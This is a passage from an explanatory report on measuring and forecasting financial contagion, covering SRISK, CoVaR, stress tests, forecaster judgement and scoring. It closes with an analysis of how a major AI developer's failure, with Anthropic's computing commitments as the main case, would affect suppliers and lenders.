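Another approach uses share prices, which are public and change daily. It starts from value at risk (VaR), the loss a firm should exceed only on a small share of days or weeks, such as 5%. CoVaR is the value at risk of the whole financial system when one firm is in distress. Economists usually report the change in CoVaR, which compares the system's risk in a very bad week for the firm with that in a typical week for the firm.

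Suppose that when a bank has a typical week, the financial system has a 5% chance of losing more than 3% of its value. When the bank has a very bad week, the system has a 5% chance of losing more than 7%. The change in CoVaR is the difference between those two losses, 4 percentage points. This difference does not show that the bank caused the extra risk, because a fall in house prices could hurt the bank and the system together.

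SRISK estimates how much capital a firm would lack if the stock market fell sharply. Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, define it as:

SRISK = kD − (1 − k)W(1 − LRMES)

Here D is the book value of the firm's debt and W is the market value of its shares. The fraction of its total value that a prudent firm should hold as capital is k, usually 8%. LRMES, the long-run marginal expected shortfall, is the fraction of W that the firm would be expected to lose in the crisis. Brownlees and Engle define a crisis as a market fall of more than 10% over a month, while other versions use 40% over six months.

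Suppose a bank has debt of 900 and shares worth 100, and would lose 40% of its share value in a crisis. Then:

SRISK = 0.08 × 900 − 0.92 × 100 × 0.60 = 72 − 55.2 = 16.8

The same answer follows from the bank's accounts after the crisis. Its shares are worth 60 and its debt is still 900, so its total value is 960. It needs capital equal to 8% of that, or 76.8, so it is 16.8 short. Before the crisis it needed 80 and had 100, so it looked safe.

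A high SRISK means that a general fall in the market would hurt the firm badly, but it does not measure how much the firm's failure would hurt others. SRISK's designers reason that a failure does the most damage when other firms are too short of capital to take over the failed firm's business, so they add up the shortfalls across the system. They leave out firms with surplus capital because those firms may not rescue weak ones in a crisis.

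### How the share-price measures did in tests

SRISK, calculated with data from the first quarter of 2005, ranked Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers among the firms that would add most to a shortage of capital. By the end of 2008, Morgan Stanley had taken public money and the other four had failed or needed a rescue. Brownlees and Engle also found that firms with a higher SRISK before the crisis received more capital support from the Federal Reserve, even after allowing for size.

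Officials did worse. Dowd (2014), in *Math Gone Mad*, lists some forecasts by Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve. In May 2007 Bernanke did not expect significant spillovers from subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit). In February 2008 he did not anticipate serious trouble at the largest banks. In July 2008 he said that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were "in no danger of failing", less than two months before the government took them over. Dowd is a harsh critic of the Federal Reserve and chose its worst misses, but these were public forecasts by its chairman about the firms that mattered most.

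The comparison still gives SRISK an unfair advantage, because economists developed it after the crisis, when they already knew which firms had collapsed. A harder test uses crises that did not influence its design.

Brownlees, Chabot and colleagues (*Back to the Future*, 2018) collected balance sheets and share prices for 92 New York banks and trust companies between 1866 and 1933. The period included eight panics and ended before federal deposit insurance, so depositors had good reason to run on banks they thought were weak. For each panic, the researchers calculated CoVaR and SRISK using only earlier data and checked whether the measures identified the banks that then lost the most deposits.

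Both measures helped identify the riskiest banks up to six months before a panic. Before the panic of 1873, SRISK ranked the Fourth National Bank as the riskiest in New York, and that bank then lost the most deposits. Ranking banks by size matched the later losses about as closely. After the researchers controlled for size, ordinary VaR and other standard measures, only SRISK still added information. The ratio of a bank's assets to its capital was almost no help.

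The measures also depended on covering the right firms. The panic of 1907 began at trust companies, which did much of the work of banks under lighter rules. Many depositors who fled the trusts moved their money into the banks that the researchers were studying. An official who applied the measures to those banks' deposits would have concluded that the system was fairly stable. The simulations had a similar problem in 2008, when they left out money market funds.

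Forecasting the timing of a panic was much harder. Changes in total CoVaR and SRISK only weakly predicted falls in deposits across the system. Brownlees and colleagues concluded that "it appears we have made little progress" on predicting the next crisis. The measures also identified the banks that lost deposits in recessions without a panic, which suggests that they detect general weakness rather than contagion.

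SRISK also usually understated the damage, except in the panic of 1931, when its predictions were about right. For each extra dollar of capital shortfall it predicted, a bank's actual shortfall was typically about two dollars larger. One reason is that the calculation assumed financial shares would fall by 10%, and they can fall much further in a crisis.

Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret (2024), in *Systemic Risk Measures*, extended the tests to American financial firms from 1927 to 2023. Firms with higher readings had lower returns and more volatile shares in later periods of stress. Adding the measures to data from the banks' accounts also improved predictions of which banks would fail. But the researchers identified the periods of stress in hindsight. In a revised version, Acharya and colleagues write that the measures are better at ranking firms within a crisis than at predicting results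 for the whole system.

These tests therefore support forecasts of which firms are weak, but give much less support to forecasts of whether a weak firm's failure will bring down others. All three teams checked their rankings mainly against what happened to the ranked firms, such as lost deposits, falling share prices or emergency loans. To test a forecast of contagion, they would need to know how much damage each firm's failure had caused elsewhere.

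### When the rankings change

The rankings also depend on how researchers define a shortage of capital. A Federal Reserve (2020) staff note compared standard SRISK with a version using a different definition. The standard version assigned no risk to four of America's most important banks, including the two largest, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. Under the new definition, Wells Fargo's share of the total risk rose from zero to 12.2%, while Morgan Stanley's fell from 29.4% to 17.6%. Brownlees and Engle had found their rankings stable when they varied their settings within reasonable limits, but they did not test a change in the definition.

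The estimated shortfalls are more sensitive to the inputs than the rankings are. In the example above, raising the required capital from 8% to 10% more than doubles the bank's shortfall, from 16.8 to 36. If its shares were worth 200 instead of 100, the shortfall would become a surplus of 38.4.

That second change shows the main weakness of any measure based on share prices. In a boom, investors bid up bank shares, which makes the banks seem to need less capital. If investors are too optimistic, SRISK will be too low. Acharya and colleagues found that American financial firms had a capital surplus on average in the late 1990s and early 2000s, because their share prices were high relative to their debts.

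Share prices still have an advantage over official capital ratios, which rely on accounting values that can be out of date. Acharya and colleagues argue that before 2008 those ratios created a false impression that banks had plenty of capital.

### Stress tests

A stress test calculates how much each bank would lose in an imagined disaster, such as a deep recession. Before 2008 many central banks ran such tests, and some also simulated banks failing to repay each other. Claudio Borio, Mathias Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis, economists at the BIS, later concluded that stress tests are poorly suited to giving early warning in calm times, though they can help officials manage a crisis that has already begun.

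One reason is that a test is only as severe as its assumptions. In Dowd's example, a bank pools 100 mortgages, each with a 4% chance of default, and divides the pool into ten layers. The bottom layer bears the first losses, and the second loses nothing until the bottom one is wiped out. If defaults are independent and a defaulted mortgage is worth nothing, the chance of being wiped out is 0.68% for the bottom layer and about three in a billion for the second.

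Defaults are not independent if house prices fall everywhere. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a housing slump, and 31% of the mortgages default in a slump but only 1% otherwise. The average default rate is still 4%, but the chance of wiping out the second layer rises to almost 10%. Analysts before the crisis had little reason to choose these numbers, because American house prices had not fallen nationwide in the data they used. A common shock that was quite likely therefore looked almost impossible in their models.

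Banks' own risk models had a similar problem. Dowd describes a 2002 study of six large American banks by Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien. The banks' estimates of their daily value at risk were reliable in quiet markets and often badly wrong in volatile ones. A simple statistical rule that gave more weight to recent swings adapted faster, although it used only the banks' daily profits and losses. In August 1998, LTCM's model estimated that the fund should lose more than about $30 million on only one day in a hundred, but its average daily loss that month was about three times that amount. Brownlees and Engle use a related rule to estimate how far a firm's shares would fall in a crisis, which may be one reason SRISK reacts quickly.

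The results of later stress tests still depend on the scenario chosen. The Federal Reserve's harshest scenario for 2022 was a severe recession in which interest rates fell close to zero. Lower rates would have raised the value of bonds like the ones that led to SVB's failure the next year, when rates were much higher.

### Debt prices and prediction markets

The price of insuring a firm's debt gives a more direct forecast of its failure. If creditors would recover 40% of the debt after a default, the insurer pays the other 60%. Insurance that costs 3% of the debt each year then implies a yearly chance of default of about 3% ÷ 60%, or 5%. The true chance may be lower, because insurers also charge extra for bearing the risk.

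For Lehman, the price rose for months before the bankruptcy, which was a useful warning. Upper notes that Lehman found it increasingly hard to borrow as the price rose, so the rise may also have helped cause the failure. But it was a forecast only about Lehman, not about how its failure would affect others.

Traders in a prediction market can bet directly on whether a failure will spread. Suppose they give a 10% chance that bank A will fail this year and a 2.5% chance that A and another large bank, B, will both fail. The chance that B fails if A does is then 2.5% ÷ 10%, or 25%. If B would otherwise have a 2% chance of failing, A's failure seems to make B's far more likely.

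The gap could exist without any contagion. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a recession. In a recession, A has an 80% chance of failing and B has a 30% chance. Without one, A has a 2% chance and B has a 1% chance. One bank's failure doesn't affect the other in either case. Overall, B has a 25% chance of failing if A fails and a 1.6% chance if A survives, because A's failure usually means there is a recession. So a trader could price every contract correctly and still not know whether rescuing A would help B.

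As with Lehman's debt insurance, the prices also depend on whether traders expect a rescue. The price for B's failure may be low because traders expect A to be rescued. An official who takes that price as proof that A can safely fail may then decide not to rescue A, making the price too low.

A forecaster's score on questions like these would also rest on very few events. Only four American banks with more than $100 billion in assets have ever failed, three of them within eight weeks in 2023.

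## Why do forecasts of contagion go wrong?

Large failures are too rare for statistics to settle why forecasters misjudge them, but the six usual explanations predict different mistakes, so we can check which ones fit the cases. Three concern the financial system. Small differences in confidence can decide whether lenders run, nobody can see every exposure, and a loss that many firms share can look like one firm's problem. The other three concern the forecasters. Their warnings change what happens, they may rely too heavily on the last crisis or on models that leave out banks, and they face lopsided rewards and penalties.

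### Small differences in confidence

In models of bank runs, lenders stay if a bank could repay more than a certain share of them and run if it could not. If real lenders behave this way, forecasts will often predict too much contagion or too little, and the timing of a run will surprise even well-informed people. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, compare economies to the forces in the ground before an earthquake, which can stay in balance for years until a tiny change upsets them. They think economies are even harder to predict, because people keep adapting to each other's predictions. Before the Arab uprisings of 2011, American intelligence analysts had often reported that Tunisia and Egypt were unstable, but they could not have known that one fruit seller's protest would set off the revolts.

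Forecasters can still give a useful probability when a run depends on a threshold. Suppose lenders run on any bank that could repay fewer than 83% of them. A forecaster estimates that one bank could repay 85%, and about two thirds of her estimates fall within 5 percentage points of the truth. If her errors follow a bell curve, she should estimate a 34% chance of a run. If better data cut her typical error to 1 point and she still estimated 85%, she should lower that chance to about 2%.

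Thresholds are therefore a fair excuse for a forecaster who gave a panic a one-in-three chance and guessed the wrong side of the threshold. They are not an excuse for the Federal Reserve staff of September 2008, whose forecasts gave little weight to a financial collapse. They also don't explain why runs in the old newspaper records destroyed weak banks much more often than strong ones. Thresholds fit the timing of Silicon Valley Bank's failure better. Its losses on bonds were already public, but nothing in its accounts indicated that depositors would leave on 9 March.

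Former officials have used unpredictability as a more general defence. Timothy Geithner wrote in his memoir that "financial crises can't be reliably anticipated or preempted". Two economists dispute this in *Two myths about the 2008 crisis*, a World Economic Forum column. By the summer of 2008, the International Monetary Fund was predicting that American banks would lose hundreds of billions of dollars, and the economists argue that such losses make a panic much more likely when banks have borrowed heavily. Geithner is right that the date of a crisis can't be predicted, but the economists make the better case that officials could have seen the risk rising.

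### Exposures that nobody can see

If hidden exposures are the main problem, the surprises should come from links that nobody had mapped, and people with better access to information should forecast better. There is good evidence for the first prediction. Zeckhauser (2011), in *Causes of the Financial Crisis*, notes that AIG had insured about $440 billion of other people's debt through credit default swaps, a figure missing from its annual reports. He suspects that even the people running AIG didn't know the full extent of its exposure.

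The Federal Reserve had similar gaps. In June 2008, three months after the run on Bear Stearns, it still had no hard numbers on the makeup of the run, according to the Levy Economics Institute (2024), which draws on transcripts of Fed meetings. Charles Plosser, president of the Philadelphia Fed, asked what collateral Lehman had posted for emergency loans. The Fed learned what collateral it had taken only after it had made the loans. The president of the Dallas Fed said he could understand criticism that the Fed was "almost lending blind".

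Fisher (2014), a law professor, asked in *Predicting a Heart Attack* whether Lehman's shareholders could have seen its collapse coming. He examined what the firm had disclosed by January 2008 and then between 10 March, when Bear Stearns began its last week, and 20 June. Lehman had filed everything that securities law required, but Fisher found virtually no warning in these disclosures that it might run out of cash.

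One gap concerned triparty repos, in which a clearing bank stands between the borrower and its lenders. Lehman financed almost 30% of its assets this way. A repo lender protects itself with a "haircut", lending less than the collateral is worth, such as $95 against $100 of bonds. If the haircut rises from 5% to 10%, the borrower must find another $5. On Lehman's $188 billion of triparty repos, the same increase would have forced it to find roughly $10 billion in cash, perhaps overnight. Fisher argues that many of these lenders mostly ignored information about Lehman until a shock came, and then withdrew.

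The other gap was what Fisher calls the endgame, the last attempt to find a buyer. He concludes that no disclosure could have warned investors of either danger in time. His conclusion is convincing for the endgame, since nobody could have disclosed in June that British regulators would insist on a shareholder vote in September. It is less convincing for the repos, because Lehman published the $188 billion figure in July, two months before it failed. Outsiders could see how much it depended on these lenders, though not when they would stop lending.

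The evidence that better access to information brings better forecasts is much weaker. Federal Reserve staff who had studied Lehman and supervisors who had criticised Silicon Valley Bank both underestimated what followed. Missing information can lead forecasters to overstate the danger as well as understate it. Conover overstated it in 1984, when he did not know how much Continental's creditors would recover.

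Zeckhauser explains why private firms don't fill the gaps. Suppose ten firms hold the same doubtful asset, and a proper investigation costs 5. The findings would be worth 3 to the most exposed firm and 1 to each of the others, or 12 in total, but no firm will spend 5 to gain 3. He proposes that the government choose one firm for investigation and charge it 40% of the cost, with the others sharing the rest. If it chose the most exposed firm, that firm would pay 2 and the others about 0.33 each, so all ten would gain. The investigation could uncover a bad asset, but it would not reveal which lenders were about to panic.

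### Shared losses mistaken for one firm's trouble

The first firm to fail is often the weakest of many that made the same bet. A forecaster who treats its failure as an isolated case will miss the ones that follow. Morgan Stanley's analysts treated Silicon Valley Bank's failure this way. The Federal Reserve made the same mistake on a larger scale. As late as August 2008, it expected only a small slowdown if house prices kept falling, according to the World Economic Forum column.

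Forecasters can also mistake losses from a common shock for contagion, and then expect too much from a rescue. The rescue of LTCM, for example, could not undo the harm that Russia's default had done to other investors.

Forecasters who find a loss shared by many firms must still judge whether it will bring down the financial system. Zeckhauser compares the mortgage losses that began the 2008 crisis with the fall in technology shares in 2001 and 2002. He considers the earlier fall just as important in itself, but it hurt investors without bringing down the system. In 2008, about $1 trillion of subprime mortgages led to losses of about $20 trillion. He attributes the difference to complicated financial products that had left firms exposed to one another without understanding how much. How the losers had funded their investments probably mattered too. Someone who owns shares outright can lose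 half their value without defaulting, while an investment bank that borrows overnight against mortgage securities cannot.

This explanation is one of the easier ones to act on because the relevant data often exist. For example, measures of capital shortfalls based on share prices existed in July 2008.

### Warnings that change what happens

A forecast of contagion can cause a rescue, which makes officials' warnings look worse than they are. Suppose officials warn about 100 failures, each of which really has a 60% chance of starting a panic. They rescue 90 of the firms, and the rescues always work. Only the other ten firms can start a panic, and on average six of them do. Anyone who compared warnings with panics would count 94 false alarms, although rescues had prevented panics in 54 of those cases.

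In practice nobody can observe the 54. Tetlock discusses this kind of problem in the opening chapter of his book on political experts, reproduced in Barnes & Noble's *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*. Claims about what would have happened under a different policy are hard to refute, so people on both sides use them to protect their views. Isaac's warning about Continental was such a claim, and so is any critic's confident statement that the rescue was unnecessary.

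Warnings might also start runs. Changpeng Zhao helped set off the run on FTX, but he did so by announcing a large sale, not just by making a forecast. There is little evidence that words alone bring down sound firms. In the historical newspaper study, false rumours or confusion explained little more than 1% of runs, and few of those ended in failure. Reassurance doesn't reliably stop a run either, and it didn't stop the run on Continental.

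Expecting a rescue has a slower effect. It can make creditors complacent and make a failure without a rescue more of a shock. Economists' forecasts around Lehman are consistent with this. Kannan and Koehler-Geib tracked average growth forecasts for eleven large economies. These had slipped gradually since August 2007 and fell sharply only when Lehman collapsed, while disagreement among forecasters rose. But the same pattern would appear if economists had underestimated how much damage a bankruptcy would do.

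Better data about firms would not solve this problem. Forecasters could at least give two probabilities of a panic, one if officials act and one if they don't. Only one could be checked against what happened, but nobody could later swap one for the other.

### How experts judge

Some of the errors may come from how experts think. Tetlock, the psychologist whose team won the forecasting tournaments, ran the best-known test of this. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years. On each question, they rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Gardner and Tetlock count about 28,000 predictions, and WNYC more than 82,000. The counts probably differ because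 each prediction contained three ratings.

The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Experts were also overconfident. Events they called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time, Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who says 90% about events that happen 70% of the time averages 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as someone who says 50% about everything. Saying 70% would have scored 0.21.

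Better forecasters differed from worse ones in their style of thinking. Tetlock called one group hedgehogs, after an old Greek line that the hedgehog knows one big thing. They applied a single theory to many subjects and often called outcomes certain or impossible. The other group, the foxes, drew on many sources, changed direction mid-argument and were happy to say "maybe". The hedgehogs did worse than random guessing. The foxes did better than random guessing and sometimes better than the simple rule.

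Reviewers often exaggerated how badly Tetlock's experts did. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. The value of expertise therefore depends on the subject, and Tetlock's questions about elections, policies and growth don't show how much it helps when a bank is failing. The contagion cases include too few forecasts to show this either. Conover's certainty about Continental was probably misplaced, but Leland Miller's equally firm forecast about Evergrande held up outside China.

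The same researchers also say that people tend to underestimate how risk builds up over time. If a panic has a 3% chance of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, so someone who uses the 3% figure to plan for the decade will be badly prepared.

Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017), in *Seeing Like the Fed*, offer a different account of the failures of 2008, which centers on the theories economists use. Their 2014 working paper, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, describes how they studied transcripts of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee from 2000 to 2008. They ran a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together, on the transcripts and then read them closely.

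The committee's conversations focused throughout on macroeconomics, the study of growth, inflation and unemployment in the whole economy. Members discussed parts of the problem separately, without connecting foreclosures to the securities built from mortgages, or those securities to the wider economy. Even after Lehman collapsed, they showed little recognition that a serious meltdown was under way. Fligstein and colleagues add that members generally interpreted uncomfortable facts positively and treated anomalies as normal or marginal.

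The transcripts may understate what officials knew, because a committee that sets interest rates will naturally talk about inflation and growth, and officials arranged emergency loans elsewhere. But a second study makes this objection less persuasive. In *What Were They Thinking?* (2015), Golub, Kaya and Reay also searched the Federal Reserve's public documents. According to their summary on VoxEU, very few of the 1,000 to 1,500 issued each year discussed risks to the whole financial system.

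Some people at the Federal Reserve's 2008 meetings did see the danger. Equitable Growth's *Reading the Federal Reserve's 2008 Meeting Transcripts* counts five who broadly understood the situation, among them William Dudley of the New York Fed and Janet Yellen, then president of the San Francisco Fed. Yellen was a leading macroeconomist, so training in macroeconomics didn't make the crisis impossible to see, though it probably made it easier for the others to overlook. Academic economists were slow too. Levy, Mayer and Raviv (2022) analysed 14,270 working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American network of economists, and found little work on crises before 2008 and much more soon afterwards.

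That switch fits the idea that the last case dominates people's thinking, which would lead them to miss panics after a calm spell and raise false alarms after a crisis. The period after 2008 fits well, since commentators compared failures as different as Evergrande and FTX to Lehman. The evidence from before 2008 is more mixed. Golub and his colleagues searched 14,253 Federal Reserve documents from 1998 to 2008 and found LTCM, the previous great scare, in only 12, so it hardly dominated the Fed's public work. Project Syndicate's *The Regulatory Confidence Cycle* notes that even after the more recent failure of Bear Stearns, the Fed's leaders thought the system was strong enough to prevent a crisis.

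### Who gets blamed and who gets heard

Officials have reason to worry more about allowing a panic than about carrying out an unnecessary rescue. Suppose a panic would cost ten times as much as a rescue, so that a rescue is worthwhile when the chance of panic is above 10%. If the public would blame an official fifty times as much for a panic as for an unnecessary rescue, the official would want a rescue whenever that chance was above 2%. The legal test for protecting a failed American bank's uninsured depositors adds to the pressure, because officials can meet it only by forecasting serious harm.

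This incentive predicts that officials will sound alarmed around rescues. Their strong warnings after Continental, LTCM and Bear Stearns fit that prediction, though they would have given the same warnings if the danger had been real. Lehman does not fit, because by then the public was blaming officials for rescues, as Paulson had complained. The incentive therefore reverses after several recent rescues. *Unpacking and Reorienting Executive Subcultures of Modern Finance*, a conference paper, interprets later quarrels between Congress, the Federal Reserve and bank executives partly as attempts to avoid blame.

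Before a failure, officials have the opposite incentive, because a public warning might start the run they fear. Conover's denial in 1984 and the Swiss authorities' statement about Credit Suisse in 2023 both came days before a rescue. Public reassurances are so weak as evidence of what officials believe that the private transcripts from September 2008 are much better evidence. Zeckhauser proposes a separate body to assess risks to the whole system, but doubts whether it should have strong regulatory powers. He argues that if it could impose severe restrictions, it might be reluctant to use them and so play down the dangers it found.

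Confident commentators get more attention. Tetlock's example is a television producer choosing between an expert who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia and one who explains why the status quo will probably continue. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that better-known experts made slightly worse forecasts in his data. Tetlock and colleagues also expected specialists to exaggerate the risks in their own field, since alarm makes their knowledge seem more important, but noted that too many false alarms damage a profession's reputation.

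This explains the forecasts newspapers quote better than it explains the views of most experts. Most published forecasts about Evergrande, for instance, were not alarming. Bank analysts and executives may also have reasons to reassure people, as Jamie Dimon did after his bank bought First Republic.

### Better data and better scoring

The table lists the mistakes each explanation tends to produce and what might reduce them. The last two columns are judgements based on the cases, since nobody has measured the effects.

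| Explanation | Typical mistake | Would better data help? | Would scoring help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small differences in confidence | Missed panics and false alarms | Somewhat, mostly in the last days | Yes, by rewarding middling probabilities |
| Hidden exposures | Missed panics when a link is unknown, false alarms when likely losses are | Yes for debts and funding, little for lenders' intentions | Little |
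| Shared loss misread | Missed panics | Yes | Somewhat |
| Warnings that change outcomes | Untestable forecasts, and missed panics when an expected rescue doesn't come | Little | Only for the course officials take |
| Experts' judgement | Missed panics after calm, false alarms after a crisis | Little, if experts ignore the data they have | Yes |
| Blame and attention | Alarm from commentators and from officials seeking a rescue, reassurance from officials before a failure | Little | Yes, if forecasters record probabilities in advance |

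Scoring has worked well on other subjects. Over four years and more than 400 questions, Tetlock's tournament forecasters had Brier scores 25% to 70% lower than their rivals', including a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. But the organisers chose questions about events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) accepts that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefit of forecaster training to fall towards zero as events become rarer.

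Their paper also shows how much skill can help. They drew hypothetical curves, based roughly on the tournament results, for ordinary forecasters and for the best, known as superforecasters. Each curve shows what share of harmless cases a forecaster must wrongly warn about to catch a given share of real dangers. The last two columns apply those rates to a set of failures in which 10% start a panic.

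| Panics caught | Harmless failures wrongly warned about, ordinary | Same, best | Warnings that come true, ordinary | Same, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 16% | 15% | 26% |
| 84% | 67% | 50% | 12% | 16% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 10% | 11% |

Forecasting skill makes a clear difference if officials accept missing half the panics. But fear of blame encourages officials to insist on catching nearly all of them. Both the best and the ordinary forecasters then warn about almost everything, and the best forecasters' warnings come true barely more often.

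The score used to judge forecasts also matters. If one forecaster gives a panic a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and the panic happens, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.998. Their logarithmic scores, the negative logarithm of the probability each gave to what happened, are 4.6 and 6.9, a much larger penalty for the forecaster who dismissed the danger. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers suggest logarithmic scoring for catastrophic risks, though in 2022 nobody had yet tested whether their methods of choosing and training forecasters would work on such events.

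## What would a major AI developer's failure do to other firms?

The failure of a major AI developer would mainly hurt the companies that supply its computing power and their lenders. Outsiders could only guess at the sums involved until October 2026, when Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027 and has not published a prospectus, so the figures for it come from announcements, press reports and its suppliers' accounts.

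### Promises to buy computing

AI developers train and run their models on specialised chips, and they mostly rent this computing power under multi-year contracts. On 10 November Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. About half of the total is due by the end of 2030, and a further $150 billion to $175 billion of agreements have no fixed amounts, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

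After the first year, the bill would therefore average roughly $117 billion a year through 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026), or about $68 billion a year. Quarterly revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year, so even much slower growth could cover the bill, but Anthropic could not pay it without further growth.

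OpenAI's commitments are harder to add up. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later the company was reportedly telling investors to expect about $600 billion in computing spending by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, but the change suggests that some of the earlier total was planned spending rather than a firm obligation.

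The table shows the largest published amounts. Most of the Anthropic figures come from a draft prospectus that CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* described in September. The SpaceX figure comes from UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. The figure for Nscale and Lambda, two smaller firms that rent out chips, comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The list is incomplete, so the column does not add up to Anthropic's total.

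| Supplier | Promised by OpenAI | Promised by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $250 billion (October 2025) | $31.4 billion, to 2033 |
| Oracle | About $300 billion (press reports, 2025) | No figure published |
| Amazon | $138 billion (two agreements, 2025 and 2026) | At least $110 billion, to 2036 |
| Google | No figure published | At least $111.1 billion, to 2033 |
| Broadcom | No figure published | About $161 billion of equipment leases |
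| SpaceX | No figure published | Up to $120.5 billion, to 2029 |
| Nscale and Lambda | No figure published | Up to $86 billion, to 2034 |

These promises make up a large part of the revenue that some cloud companies have under contract but have not yet earned. At the end of 2025 Microsoft had about $625 billion of such revenue, about 45% of it from contracts with OpenAI. Oracle (2026) reported $638 billion at the end of May, more than nine times its revenue for the year. If the reported OpenAI contract still stood in full, it would account for nearly half of the $638 billion. Amazon's cloud business had $244 billion at the end of 2025 and has since signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic worth about $210 billion.

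If a customer failed, a supplier could lose the money it has already spent on chips, buildings and power, minus whatever a new customer would pay to use them. That would be less than the whole value of the contract, because much of the $900.9 billion is for computing that suppliers have not delivered yet, and a supplier that has not bought the chips can cancel the order or find another customer.

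Contract terms also vary widely. CNA reports that about 80% of the $518 billion Anthropic had committed by September was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the computing. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a SpaceX agreement worth $1.25 billion a month that either side can leave on 90 days' notice, so only about $3.75 billion is committed at any time.

Even a non-cancellable contract gives a supplier limited protection if its customer goes bankrupt. American law lets a bankrupt company abandon contracts it no longer wants, leaving the supplier with an unsecured claim for damages. A landlord's claim for the rest of a lease is also capped, at about three years' rent at most. TeraWulf, a small data-centre company, has leased about 401 megawatts of capacity in Kentucky to Anthropic for 20 years. If Anthropic abandoned the lease in bankruptcy and a court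 treated it as an ordinary property lease, TeraWulf could claim only a fraction of the rent it had expected, and might collect only part of that.

Oracle has partly protected itself by having customers prepay for or supply $75 billion of the chips in its large AI contracts, so it did not have to raise that money. But it still spent $23.7 billion more than its business generated in the year to May 2026, so it depends on lenders in a way that Google and Microsoft do not.

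### Suppliers that are also shareholders and lenders

At the offer price of $83 a share, Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. Six suppliers and partners bought another $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering: AMD, Broadcom, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. After OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of the company, a stake then valued at about $135 billion.

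If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose the value of its stake in the company, a large customer and a product it resells. Amazon is worth trillions of dollars and could absorb all three losses. Investors who bought their stakes with borrowed money are more vulnerable. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, borrowed $40 billion in March 2026, largely to pay for its investment in OpenAI, and would still owe that money if its OpenAI shares became worthless.

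Some suppliers also lend Anthropic the money to pay them. Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of its lease payments by giving Broadcom notes (promises to pay later), according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. The notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, so $85 of notes would buy $100 of shares. Anthropic would therefore pay more to borrow just when its business was disappointing, and Broadcom would receive notes or shares instead of cash.

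### Who holds the loans on the chips

Other lenders finance the chips directly. In a typical deal, a company that exists only to own the chips borrows money to buy them, leases them to the developer, and repays the loan with the lease payments. If the developer stops paying, the lenders take the chips.

One such deal raised about $35 billion for Anthropic's chips earlier in 2026. The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal* describes how lenders divided it:

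| Amount | Who lent it | Interest | Covered by Broadcom's guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $6 billion | Banks | 1 percentage point above US government debt | Yes |
| $24 billion | Investors in asset-backed debt | 5.75% | Yes |
| $4.5 billion | Junior lenders, repaid last | 8.5% | No |

A second deal, announced in October, is worth $63 billion. About $43.5 billion of it is senior debt arranged by Bank of America, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley, and the investment firm Blackstone is providing junior debt, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). Chip deliveries begin in 2027, so most of the risk from this loan is still to come.

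Broadcom could have to pay up to $29 billion under its guarantee on the first deal and about $43 billion under the second. The total exceeds its revenue of about $64 billion for the 2025 financial year. Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest technology companies, but warned that its risk would grow if it made several such deals in a short time. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, said that guarantees like these may protect each lender while concentrating the risk elsewhere in the financial system. A forecaster who looked only at the lenders would miss Broadcom's exposure.

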